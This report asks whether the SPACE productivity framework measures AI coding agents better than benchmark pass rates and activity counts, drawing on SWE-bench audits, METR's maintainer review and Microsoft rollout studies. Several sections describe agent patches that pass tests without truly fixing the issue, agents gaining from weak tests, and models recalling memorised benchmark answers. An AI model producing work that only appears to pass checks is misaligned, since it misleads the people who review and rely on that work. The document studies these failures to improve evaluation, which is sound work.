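# Can the SPACE framework evaluate AI coding agents better than benchmarks and activity counts?

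## The SPACE framework and the coding agents it is asked to judge

The SPACE framework divides software developers' productivity into five dimensions, whose initials form its name: satisfaction (which includes well-being), performance, activity, communication (which includes collaboration) and efficiency (which includes flow, or uninterrupted progress). Six researchers at GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Victoria published it in 2021, more than a year before AI coding assistants came into wide use. They argued that no single number can measure productivity, and that a company should combine several measures, some from system records and some from asking developers directly.

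Companies now want to know what coding agents do for them. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits, runs and tests code over many steps to complete a task. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July 2026, 90% of respondents used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily.

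The evidence about coding agents usually consists of pass rates and activity counts. A pass rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks on which an agent's code passes the automated tests. An activity count is the number of actions or outputs, such as commits, pull requests or lines of code. Whether SPACE measures anything that these numbers don't depends partly on how software is made and which parts of that process the agents handle.

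### From task to release

Software teams mostly follow a common sequence, which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes before measuring AI's effect on it. Work starts with an issue, a written description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. Once the team agrees on what it wants, a developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a parallel version of the code where changes don't affect anyone else's work. The developer records progress in commits. Each commit groups related changes under a short description, and the team can reverse it later.

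When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the shared code. Colleagues then review it and may ask for revisions. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, review lets them catch problems before the changes reach the main branch, discuss particular lines, and keep a history of what changed and why. A maintainer, someone with the authority to decide, merges or rejects the pull request. Later, the team packages the merged code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

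Demirer and colleagues describe coding output as a hierarchy in which lines of code make up files, files make up commits, commits make up pull requests, and so on through projects to releases. Counts from different layers are therefore not interchangeable. A thousand new lines may fill one commit or fifty, and a pull request may never get past review. Developers also put much of their effort into work that none of these counts include. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity*, a teaching text, cites a field study that followed 20 developers for two weeks and found that they spent roughly a quarter of the working day coding and most of the rest on meetings, email and coordination.

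AI tools have entered the hierarchy at higher and higher levels. Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests code as developers type, which helps them write lines faster but leaves every later step to people.

Synchronous agents followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task in a prompt, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and revises its work. The developer watches, approves or corrects the changes, and remains responsible for getting them into the shared code. In Demirer and colleagues' terms, a synchronous agent partly automates the writing of code and files, because a person must still check its output. It only augments the work on commits and pull requests, for example by summarizing changes.

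An asynchronous agent takes a task, works alone and returns a finished proposal. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A developer can assign it an issue as they would to a colleague, and the agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, edits the code, runs tests and pushes commits to a draft pull request. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task is currently limited to one repository and one pull request, and each session lasts at most 59 minutes. An organization can also run the agent on a schedule or whenever somebody opens an issue, so a pull request may appear that no developer specifically requested.

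The two kinds of agent overlap. Demirer and colleagues point out that Codex and Claude Code work in either mode, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises. The mode still affects what a company can measure. GitHub notes that decisions made during a session with an assistant in the developer's own editor leave no trace unless somebody commits them, whereas the cloud agent's steps appear in commits and logs. Telemetry, the data that development tools and production systems record automatically, is therefore much more detailed for asynchronous agents, and a company that relies on it may overlook much of what synchronous agents do.

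### The five dimensions

Nicole Forsgren, the lead author of SPACE, had earlier co-created the DORA measures of software delivery and wanted something that addressed developer productivity more broadly, according to Engineering Enablement's *Five years later*. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey, Maddila and colleagues, 2021) presents the framework as an answer to five myths.

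Forsgren and colleagues describe five myths about developer productivity. One of the most common is that productivity is all about activity. A rise in commits may mean that better tools have removed obstacles, or that developers are working long hours to make up for bad systems or a badly planned schedule, and the count looks the same either way. Another myth is that productivity concerns only individual performance, but a developer who maximizes personal output can slow everybody else down. The other three are that one metric can measure everything, that measures are useful only to managers, and that productivity depends only on engineering systems and tools. Forsgren and colleagues answer the last by pointing to mentoring, morale building and knowledge sharing, "invisible" work that is rarely recorded.

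The best example in "The SPACE of Developer Productivity" comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. When many workplaces sent people home, commits rose and teams merged pull requests faster. Qualitative data from the same period showed that some developers were struggling and some were close to burnout. Anyone with only the activity data would have concluded that things were going well.

| Dimension | What it covers | Two example metrics |
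|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How fulfilled developers feel with their work, team, tools and culture, and how healthy and happy they are | Employee satisfaction; burnout |
| Performance | The outcome of a system or process | Reliability of the service; customer adoption |
| Activity | The count of actions or outputs | Number of commits; number of deployments |
| Communication and collaboration | How people and teams talk and work together | Quality of code reviews; onboarding time for new members |
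| Efficiency and flow | Progress on work with minimal interruptions or delays | Number of handoffs in a process; perceived ability to stay in flow |

Performance is the dimension companies care about most, and it is the hardest to measure. A developer who writes a lot of code may write poor code, good code may not give customers anything they value, and a feature customers love may not help the business. Even when a contribution leads to a business result, the developer may just have been given a more important assignment than a colleague. Forsgren and colleagues therefore recommend measuring outcomes over output. In their account, performance at its simplest is whether the code reliably did what it was supposed to do.

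Each dimension applies at three levels: the individual, the team or group, and the system, which is the whole path of work through, for example, a development pipeline. Commits describe an individual, while uptime and deployment frequency describe a system. Some metrics belong to more than one level. Review speed can depend on both the reviewer and the team, since a reviewer might finish within an hour while team policy keeps every review open for 24 hours.

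SPACE sorts metrics into categories less strictly than the table suggests. Forsgren and colleagues list story points (a team's own estimates of the size of its tasks) under performance when the team has "shipped" them and under activity when it has "completed" them, and they attach a warning to both. They also leave the choice of metrics open, so two companies could both follow SPACE and have no metric in common, which would make their results hard to compare. A benchmark, by contrast, gives every agent the same tasks and scores them the same way.

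SPACE may also have gaps. For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 developers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon about productivity with GitHub Copilot. They identified six factors, three of which they say neither SPACE nor DORA covers: self-sufficiency, long-term technical expertise, and a sense of ownership of the code. A satisfaction survey could probably include a question about ownership, but a company working from the 2021 list of metrics would have no particular reason to add one. The interviews covered a single company and excluded agentic tools.

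### Rules for choosing metrics

SPACE's rules of use matter more than its five dimensions. One rule is that a company should take metrics from at least three of them. A team that already counts commits learns little by adding pull requests and coding time, because all three measure activity. Forsgren and colleagues suggest adding developers' perception of their productivity and the time it takes to merge a pull request, which brings in two more dimensions.

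At least one metric should be perceptual, meaning that it comes from asking people about their experience. Forsgren and colleagues hold that such answers are often more accurate and complete than data from instrumented systems. Leaders who track story points but ask developers nothing cannot tell a team that is working well from one that is burning out on workarounds. Perceptual measures can also differ from each other, so one survey question will not cover everything developers could report. When Chen and colleagues surveyed BNY Mellon's engineers, satisfaction with Copilot had a correlation of only 0.34 with the time engineers believed it saved them.

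No company should use an activity metric on its own to reward or penalize anyone. It should choose metrics that are in tension with each other, so that if someone improves one at the expense of the rest, the others show the damage. Forsgren described what happens otherwise in an interview for InfoQ's *SPACE, a New Framework to Understand and Measure Developer Productivity*. A team committed to a one-hour turnaround on pull requests. The requests kept interrupting people's coding, so developers began to ignore them for a few hours at a time. Managers responded by switching on alerts for the whole team, which contributed to alert fatigue. If the team had also tracked uninterrupted time, it would have seen the harm from the target much sooner.

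The advice also includes using only a handful of metrics, because a long list confuses and discourages people. Companies should report results only for groups and without names. They should not compare survey scores between cultures where people habitually rate things higher or lower.

Code review can be measured in every SPACE dimension. For satisfaction, a company can ask developers how they regard the reviews they receive and give, and whether they feel they do an unfair share. Review speed is a performance metric, the number of reviews completed is an activity metric, and a score for how thoughtful the reviews are is a collaboration metric. For efficiency and flow, the timing of reviews matters. A developer who saves them up for one sitting protects their concentration but may leave colleagues waiting. These metrics can easily conflict. A team that adopts an agent might complete twice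 as many reviews while the reviews become more superficial and the reviewers more resentful, and an activity count would show only the increase in reviews.

Researchers have only partly followed the rules. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2025) mapped 39 peer-reviewed studies of AI assistants onto SPACE. About 90% covered at least two dimensions, but only 44% covered the recommended three, and 15% covered four or more. Satisfaction was the most studied dimension, appearing in 77% of studies, but none of those examined well-being. Communication was the least studied, at 26%, and most of that work looked at how a developer interacts with the AI, with only three studies examining collaboration between people. The review covers publications only through December 2024, so it describes research on assistants from before coding agents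 spread.

### How SPACE relates to DORA

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a long-running research program on how organizations deliver software. Its metrics are the best-known alternative to counting activity. Harvey defines five in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Three measure throughput: change lead time (from commit to running in production), deployment frequency, and failed deployment recovery time. The other two measure instability. Change fail rate is the proportion of deployments that need immediate intervention, and deployment rework rate is the proportion that are unplanned and result from a production incident. DORA had four metrics until 2024, when its researchers added the rework rate (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*).

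DORA's five delivery metrics cover only part of SPACE. Forsgren and colleagues cite two of them, deployment frequency and lead time, as measures of efficiency and flow at the level of teams and systems. None of the five measures how developers feel or how well they work together. They also begin at the commit, so if an agent halves the time needed to write a change, lead time stays the same. Third Bit observes that a team can also score well on DORA while building the wrong product.

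In *Choosing measurement frameworks to fit your organizational goals*, written for DORA, D'Angelo, Murillo and colleagues (2025) compare metrics to ingredients and frameworks to recipes, since many of the same metrics appear in several frameworks. They see no need for a new framework just because AI has arrived. A company can keep its existing metrics as a baseline and add a few, such as trust in the tools. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to detect an agent's effect, because a company that replaces all its metrics when it adopts the agent has no earlier results to compare with the new ones.

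### Pass rates, activity counts and three tests

Pass rates and activity counts, often grouped together as the crude alternatives to SPACE, measure different things at different times. A pass rate scores an agent on fixed tasks before a company deploys it, with no colleagues, customers or deadlines involved. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) gives the example of a developer who switches to a model because it scores 92% on SWE-bench, a widely quoted coding benchmark, and then gets the same or worse results on their own code.

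Activity counts measure how much people and agents produce together after the agents are deployed in a real organization. Vendors supply these counts. For example, GitHub's usage metrics include the number of pull requests created and merged, how many of the merged ones its agent created, and the median time to merge.

SPACE partly covers what benchmarks and activity counts measure. Activity is one of its five dimensions, so a company that counts pull requests already has part of a SPACE evaluation, and the question is what the other four add. Passing a benchmark's tests resembles the simplest form of SPACE's performance dimension, whether the code does what it should, and Mohamed and colleagues list passing tests among the quality metrics in the studies they reviewed. Unlike benchmarks, SPACE is meant for developers at work, where someone else has to review, run and maintain the code.

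A good measure of a coding agent should predict useful work, show what the agent caused, and be hard to game.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Lines of code have very little of it as a measure of useful work. According to Third Bit, Apple measured its programmers by lines written in the early 1980s, and Bill Atkinson submitted a timesheet showing minus 2,000 because he had replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster algorithm. What counts as useful is partly a choice of values. AI tools look good if productivity means tasks completed per hour, but the results are less clear if it means business value per quarter. SPACE does not settle that choice, though its rules make it harder to overlook.

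To show what an agent caused, a study needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the same people or teams without it. Comparing developers who use an agent with developers who don't is the easiest approach but usually a bad one. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) explains that early adopters tend to be more motivated and are more likely to be high performers already. It cites a two-year study at a large IT organization in which the developers who used Copilot were more active than the non-users even before the tool arrived. Comparing one team before and after adoption has a different problem, because staff, planning practices and the code may also have changed.

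SPACE does not prevent this problem, because its rules cover which measures to collect but not whom to compare. If the people who chose to use an agent were happier and faster to begin with, the survey and the telemetry will both overstate the agent's benefit. A company has to design its own study, ideally one that assigns the agent at random. A pass rate is better in one narrow respect, because no developer helps with the tasks and the result therefore depends only on the agent and the software around it. But it doesn't show what a team would have produced without the agent.

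Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Teams that must merge more pull requests can game the count by submitting trivial ones, and teams that must close more bugs can close them without fixing anything. An agent that opens pull requests on demand makes submitting trivial ones almost effortless. Harvey warns DORA's users about the same problem, using the example of an order that every application must deploy several times a day by the end of the year.

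SPACE makes gaming harder by combining metrics that are in tension with each other. A team can easily inflate its pull request count, but doing so while keeping review quality, reliability and satisfaction steady is harder. This protection is only as good as the metrics, and the perceptual ones have weaknesses. D'Angelo and colleagues list recall bias and social desirability bias among them, and developers who know that management has committed a large budget to an agent may rate it more favorably than they otherwise would.

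## What benchmark pass rates measure

Most pass rates that companies have quoted for coding agents come from SWE-bench, released in 2023, and two later benchmarks with the same basic design, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. All three base their tasks on changes that human developers made to real projects, and grade an agent's code by running tests on it.

### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench consists of resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark was built and includes an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In that issue, a login function queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username.

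The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. It has to find the function among Django's files, work out what to change and edit the code. The human fix was two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. The agent doesn't see that fix or the tests used to grade its work.

When the agent finishes, an automated grader applies the agent's changes (the patch) to the repository and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The agent gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

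Scores are comparable only if evaluators hold many settings constant. *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, lists the group's settings. Epoch AI uses a simple standard prompt, provides tools for running commands and editing files, and caps the amount of text a model can process. It also blocks network access and deletes any repository history from after the issue, so that an agent can't look up the human fix.

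A company rarely has this much control in ordinary work. Once a developer has fixed a bug, the company can't usefully give the same bug to a second agent, whereas an evaluator can give a benchmark task to any number of agents repeatedly. OpenAI, for example, ran its o3 model 64 times to find the tasks the model did not solve consistently. An AI company can also test a model before release, when SPACE can't help because no customer has used the model and there is nobody to survey.

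The score also depends on the test setup, including the harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. The programmer Simon Willison points out that using one prompt for every model keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the quality of each model's own harness. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Companies use a model and a harness together, so a ranking of models in a plain harness may not match the ranking of the products built on them.

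### How maintainers judged code that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a direct test of whether projects would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

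The maintainers decided whether they would merge each pull request or ask for changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code, but concedes they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

Maintainers also disagree with one another about what good code is, so some rejections depend more on the reviewer's preferences than on the quality of the agent's work. To estimate how many, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was over finishing touches rather than serious flaws.

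METR adjusted the agents' results by dividing them by 68%, the share of human patches that maintainers would merge. For example, if maintainers would merge an agent's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%, meaning it does half as well as the human patches did with the same reviewers. The automated grader's scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass its tests.

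After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

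METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the automated grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Few SWE-bench Verified tasks are very short or very long, so these estimates involve some extrapolation, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

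The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others fixed the issue but broke code elsewhere. The most serious group passed the tests without properly resolving the issue.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the pass rate rose clearly, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Across all five models, the pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than the share maintainers would merge, but METR treats this as weak evidence because the result depends heavily on which models it includes.

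Several features of the study limit what it can support:

- Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually receives comments and revises. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review.
- The maintainers worked without the automated checks they would normally have. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.
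- METR counted every patch that failed the automated grader as a rejection. When maintainers looked at 31 such patches covering 27 issues, they found valid code for only one issue, but METR had not chosen those patches at random.
- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR tested it on one benchmark with one harness.

No comparable blinded review by maintainers seems to have covered newer agents. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, warned against treating the gap as permanent, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. He argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a large shortfall can close quickly. Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would therefore be a mistake. The sounder conclusion is that tests and maintainers apply different standards, so a company can't infer one result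 from the other.

Two other studies support this conclusion. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller comparison in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on much larger changes. Test scores again overstated how much was ready to merge. In *SecProbe* (2026), a more recent benchmark of 353 security repairs, a language model rated each patch twice, and human experts examined those whose two ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100. The experts found 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete, but the true number could be higher because they looked only at disputed patches. They also judged whether the repair was complete, which is an easier standard to meet than whether a maintainer would want the code.

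METR suggests that its findings make it slightly less surprising that AI slowed experienced developers down in its early-2025 randomized trial. However, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicates that newer models speed developers up.

### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to correct known faults in SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. It published the set in August 2024, and AI companies soon quoted their scores on it in most major releases. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised others to do the same.

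The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It took 138 of the 500 tasks, all ones that o3 did not solve consistently, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every other task would score about 84%, only about three points above the best score at the time.

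In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the agent could not have known. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, produce diagrams that show type information. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the issue left out. One such task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs. The tests check all three fixes, but the agent is given a description of only one bug.

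OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's problems or answers during training. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

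OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2, for example, produced the human fix when given a fragment of the Django login issue. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of any model's score came from memory, so nobody can correct the published scores for memorization.

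OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its tasks were longer and seemed less contaminated. In July 2026 OpenAI published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which noted that pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and a review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision identified 200 of them as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and their labels put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

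If 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, solving every sound task would give a model a score of only 70%. A score of 80.3% must then include at least about ten points from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of those passes may reflect good guesses about missing requirements, and others may be incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch.

Outsiders can't identify the flawed tasks because OpenAI published its findings without labeling individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to document how people checked the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests impose, and how the score changes on a cleaner subset. Moving to private benchmarks would not be enough. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark but gave no information about what the benchmark contained.

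### Tests that are too strict or too weak

Pass rates understate an agent's ability when tests are so strict that they reject working code, and overstate it when tests check too little of the requested behavior to catch incomplete or wrong code. OpenAI found both faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

SWE-bench's test coverage is weak partly because it runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something that other files test. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests instead. An agent called CodeStory had passed 311 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the additional tests exposed errors in 26 of those solutions, lowering its score from 62.2% to 57.0%.

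*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) looked for code that the existing tests never reached, generated patches that looked right but were wrong, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. Weak tests had therefore distorted the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

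Adding a test may cause valid solutions to be rejected if the test's writer did not think of them. Human judgment is not a perfect reference either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each. All five agreed on only 62% of the patches.

The two kinds of error probably don't balance out across a large benchmark, because they affect agents differently. Agents that find their own valid solutions lose the most points to strict tests, and agents that take shortcuts gain the most from weak ones. Contamination makes this worse. OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it because they had learned unstated details that the tests required, so a model that remembers the problems can outscore one that writes better code.

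### Benchmarks in use in late 2026

AI companies and independent evaluators now use a wider set of coding benchmarks, and several of the newer ones grade more than whether the code works. The most developed of these is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and decided what would make them reject a solution.

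FrontierCode calls those conditions blockers. A patch that fails any of them scores zero, and one that passes them all is scored on further criteria such as readability. Some checks are ordinary tests, while others check whether the agent changed files it had no reason to touch. If the agent wrote tests, the grader runs them on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes on the broken version does not detect the problem. A language model assesses style and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

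One task shows how such grading can go beyond correctness. The agent must route all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. This doesn't affect the output today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to a different place from the rest. The code would pass ordinary tests, but the maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocking requirement.

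FrontierCode's standard is closer to a real review than SWE-bench's, but it is still written in advance and usually reflects one project's preferences. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of human patches that their own projects had merged, which suggests how much a single reviewer's opinion can matter. Lu and colleagues try to limit the problem by having task authors write alternative valid solutions, as well as deliberately lazy ones, and check that the grader treats each correctly. They report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check that figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info" and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

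The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), is harder. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition contrasts its short, informal prompts with those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another current benchmark. One Terminal-Bench task specifies in detail which functions a program must include, which it can omit and how much faster than the original it must run. An agent can do well on that task without having to guess unstated requirements.

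Independent researchers have built similar benchmarks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects, with must-pass criteria that check for faults a maintainer would refuse to merge. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pigott released 24 of the tasks and held back the rest.

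Some benchmarks isolate one part of a maintainer's judgment. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that reviewers raised in real pull requests into tests, and scores them separately from whether the code works. Many working patches broke at least one of these requirements. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests maintainability by having either a human or an agent make a first change to a project, then having an agent make a second change on top of it. If the second change fails more often after an agent's work than after a human's, the agent's code was harder to build on. This is closer to what maintainability means in practice than a style score is, but two changes are a small sample of those a project goes through.

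Other benchmarks focus on realism. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from private companies, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Its best performer, Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, resolved 38.8% of attempts. With only ten tasks, a few unusual ones could change the result. *SWE-Serve* (2026), which covers the software that runs AI models in production, compares the size of each patch with that of a reference solution, but says this comparison is no substitute for a maintainer's review.

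The new benchmarks don't always agree on which model is better. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee combines software benchmarks into an index on which Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra scores 164. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra leads by a wide margin, 63.7% to 46.5%. A company choosing between them would need to know which benchmark's tasks most resemble its own work, and trying both models may be the best way to find out.

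### Where pass rates fit in SPACE

Within SPACE's performance dimension, a pass rate measures only whether a single change passes a fixed set of tests. Benchmarks such as FrontierCode also assess whether a maintainer would probably want the change, but they don't measure the resulting service's reliability or whether customers adopt it.

Benchmarks also remove most of the collaboration from software work. OpenAI notes that the issues and pull requests behind SWE-Bench Pro often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The agent gets only a written description and can't ask what somebody meant. At work, an agent can improve its patch in response to comments, but somebody has to write them. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. A team could compare those two times, which a pass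 rate doesn't include, to work out whether a patch saved time even when it needed corrections.

Pass rates also omit efficiency, unless the evaluator reports it separately. Pigott found that models' median steps per run ranged from 33 to 166, with little relation to their scores. A developer waiting for a synchronous agent will notice that difference and may lose concentration. Pass rates don't measure satisfaction, since no developer takes part. The number of tasks is also fixed in advance, so pass rates can't show whether people with an agent attempt more work or choose different work.

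High scores don't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index fell short of its standard for an employee. A stricter test is whether moving to a higher-scoring model changes what a company's developers produce. A US export-control order made this possible to study in June 2026 by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Developers using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8.

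Yining Hua of Harvard compared developers' output across the interruption and found that they merged pull requests at nearly the same rate, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about Hua's paper. Five other model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase, whereas adopting a coding agent in the first place had a much larger effect. The evidence is observational, and the better model may have helped in ways that merge counts don't measure, such as with harder tasks or cleaner code.

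## Activity counts when agents write the code

Hua estimated Claude Fable 5's effect by comparing an activity count, merged pull requests, before and after developers lost the model. Companies often publish these counts without such a comparison. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Without a counterfactual, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, similarly criticizes the industry's largest claims for reporting how much code there is, or how much of it AI wrote, but not the value delivered per hour of a developer's time.

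An activity count can support a much better estimate than this. To get one, the researcher has to identify who used an agent, choose an output to count, estimate what the same people would have produced without the agent, and test other explanations for the difference.

### Finding the users and choosing the output

Researchers outside a company have to infer agent use from the traces agents leave. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces such as agent configuration files and commits that name an agent as co-author, and estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. But developers can switch off the commit traces, and some agents leave none by default. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) had to identify OpenAI Codex's pull requests by branch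 name, because Codex credits its work to the human developer. A project with no visible traces may therefore use agents heavily, and researchers who put it in the comparison group will probably underestimate any effect of agents.

Company statements can be even harder to interpret. Google's chief executive made two statements, 18 months apart, about the share of the company's code that AI generates, and the second figure was triple the first. *Vibe Coding* points out that neither statement explained how the figure was calculated, so the company may have tripled its use of AI or widened its definition of "AI-generated".

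A company's own telemetry solves much of this problem, since it records who opened a tool and on which days. The company still has to choose which output to measure. Merged pull requests are a common choice because somebody has at least agreed to accept the code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) adds that the amount of work in a pull request tends to stay fairly stable within one organization, because teams have habits and conventions about its size. The paper's data came from 2022 and 2023, when Copilot offered only autocomplete.

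### Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is one of the most detailed studies of this kind, covering tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. The researchers used company logs to study Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which developers run by typing instructions into a text terminal, between January and April 2026. They counted only pull requests that merged within 28 days of being created, so that those from April had as long to merge as those from January.

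A simple comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading, because engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week before the rollout had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were also 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used it.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues first dealt with this by building a synthetic control, an artificial comparison group designed to match the users' past output. The users were engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5 and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. The researchers also sampled engineers who never used either agent, divided them at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average daily output. They then fitted a statistical model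 to 461 days of earlier data to predict the users' output from the ten averages. The model's predictions for the period after January 5 were used to estimate what the users' output would have been without the agents.

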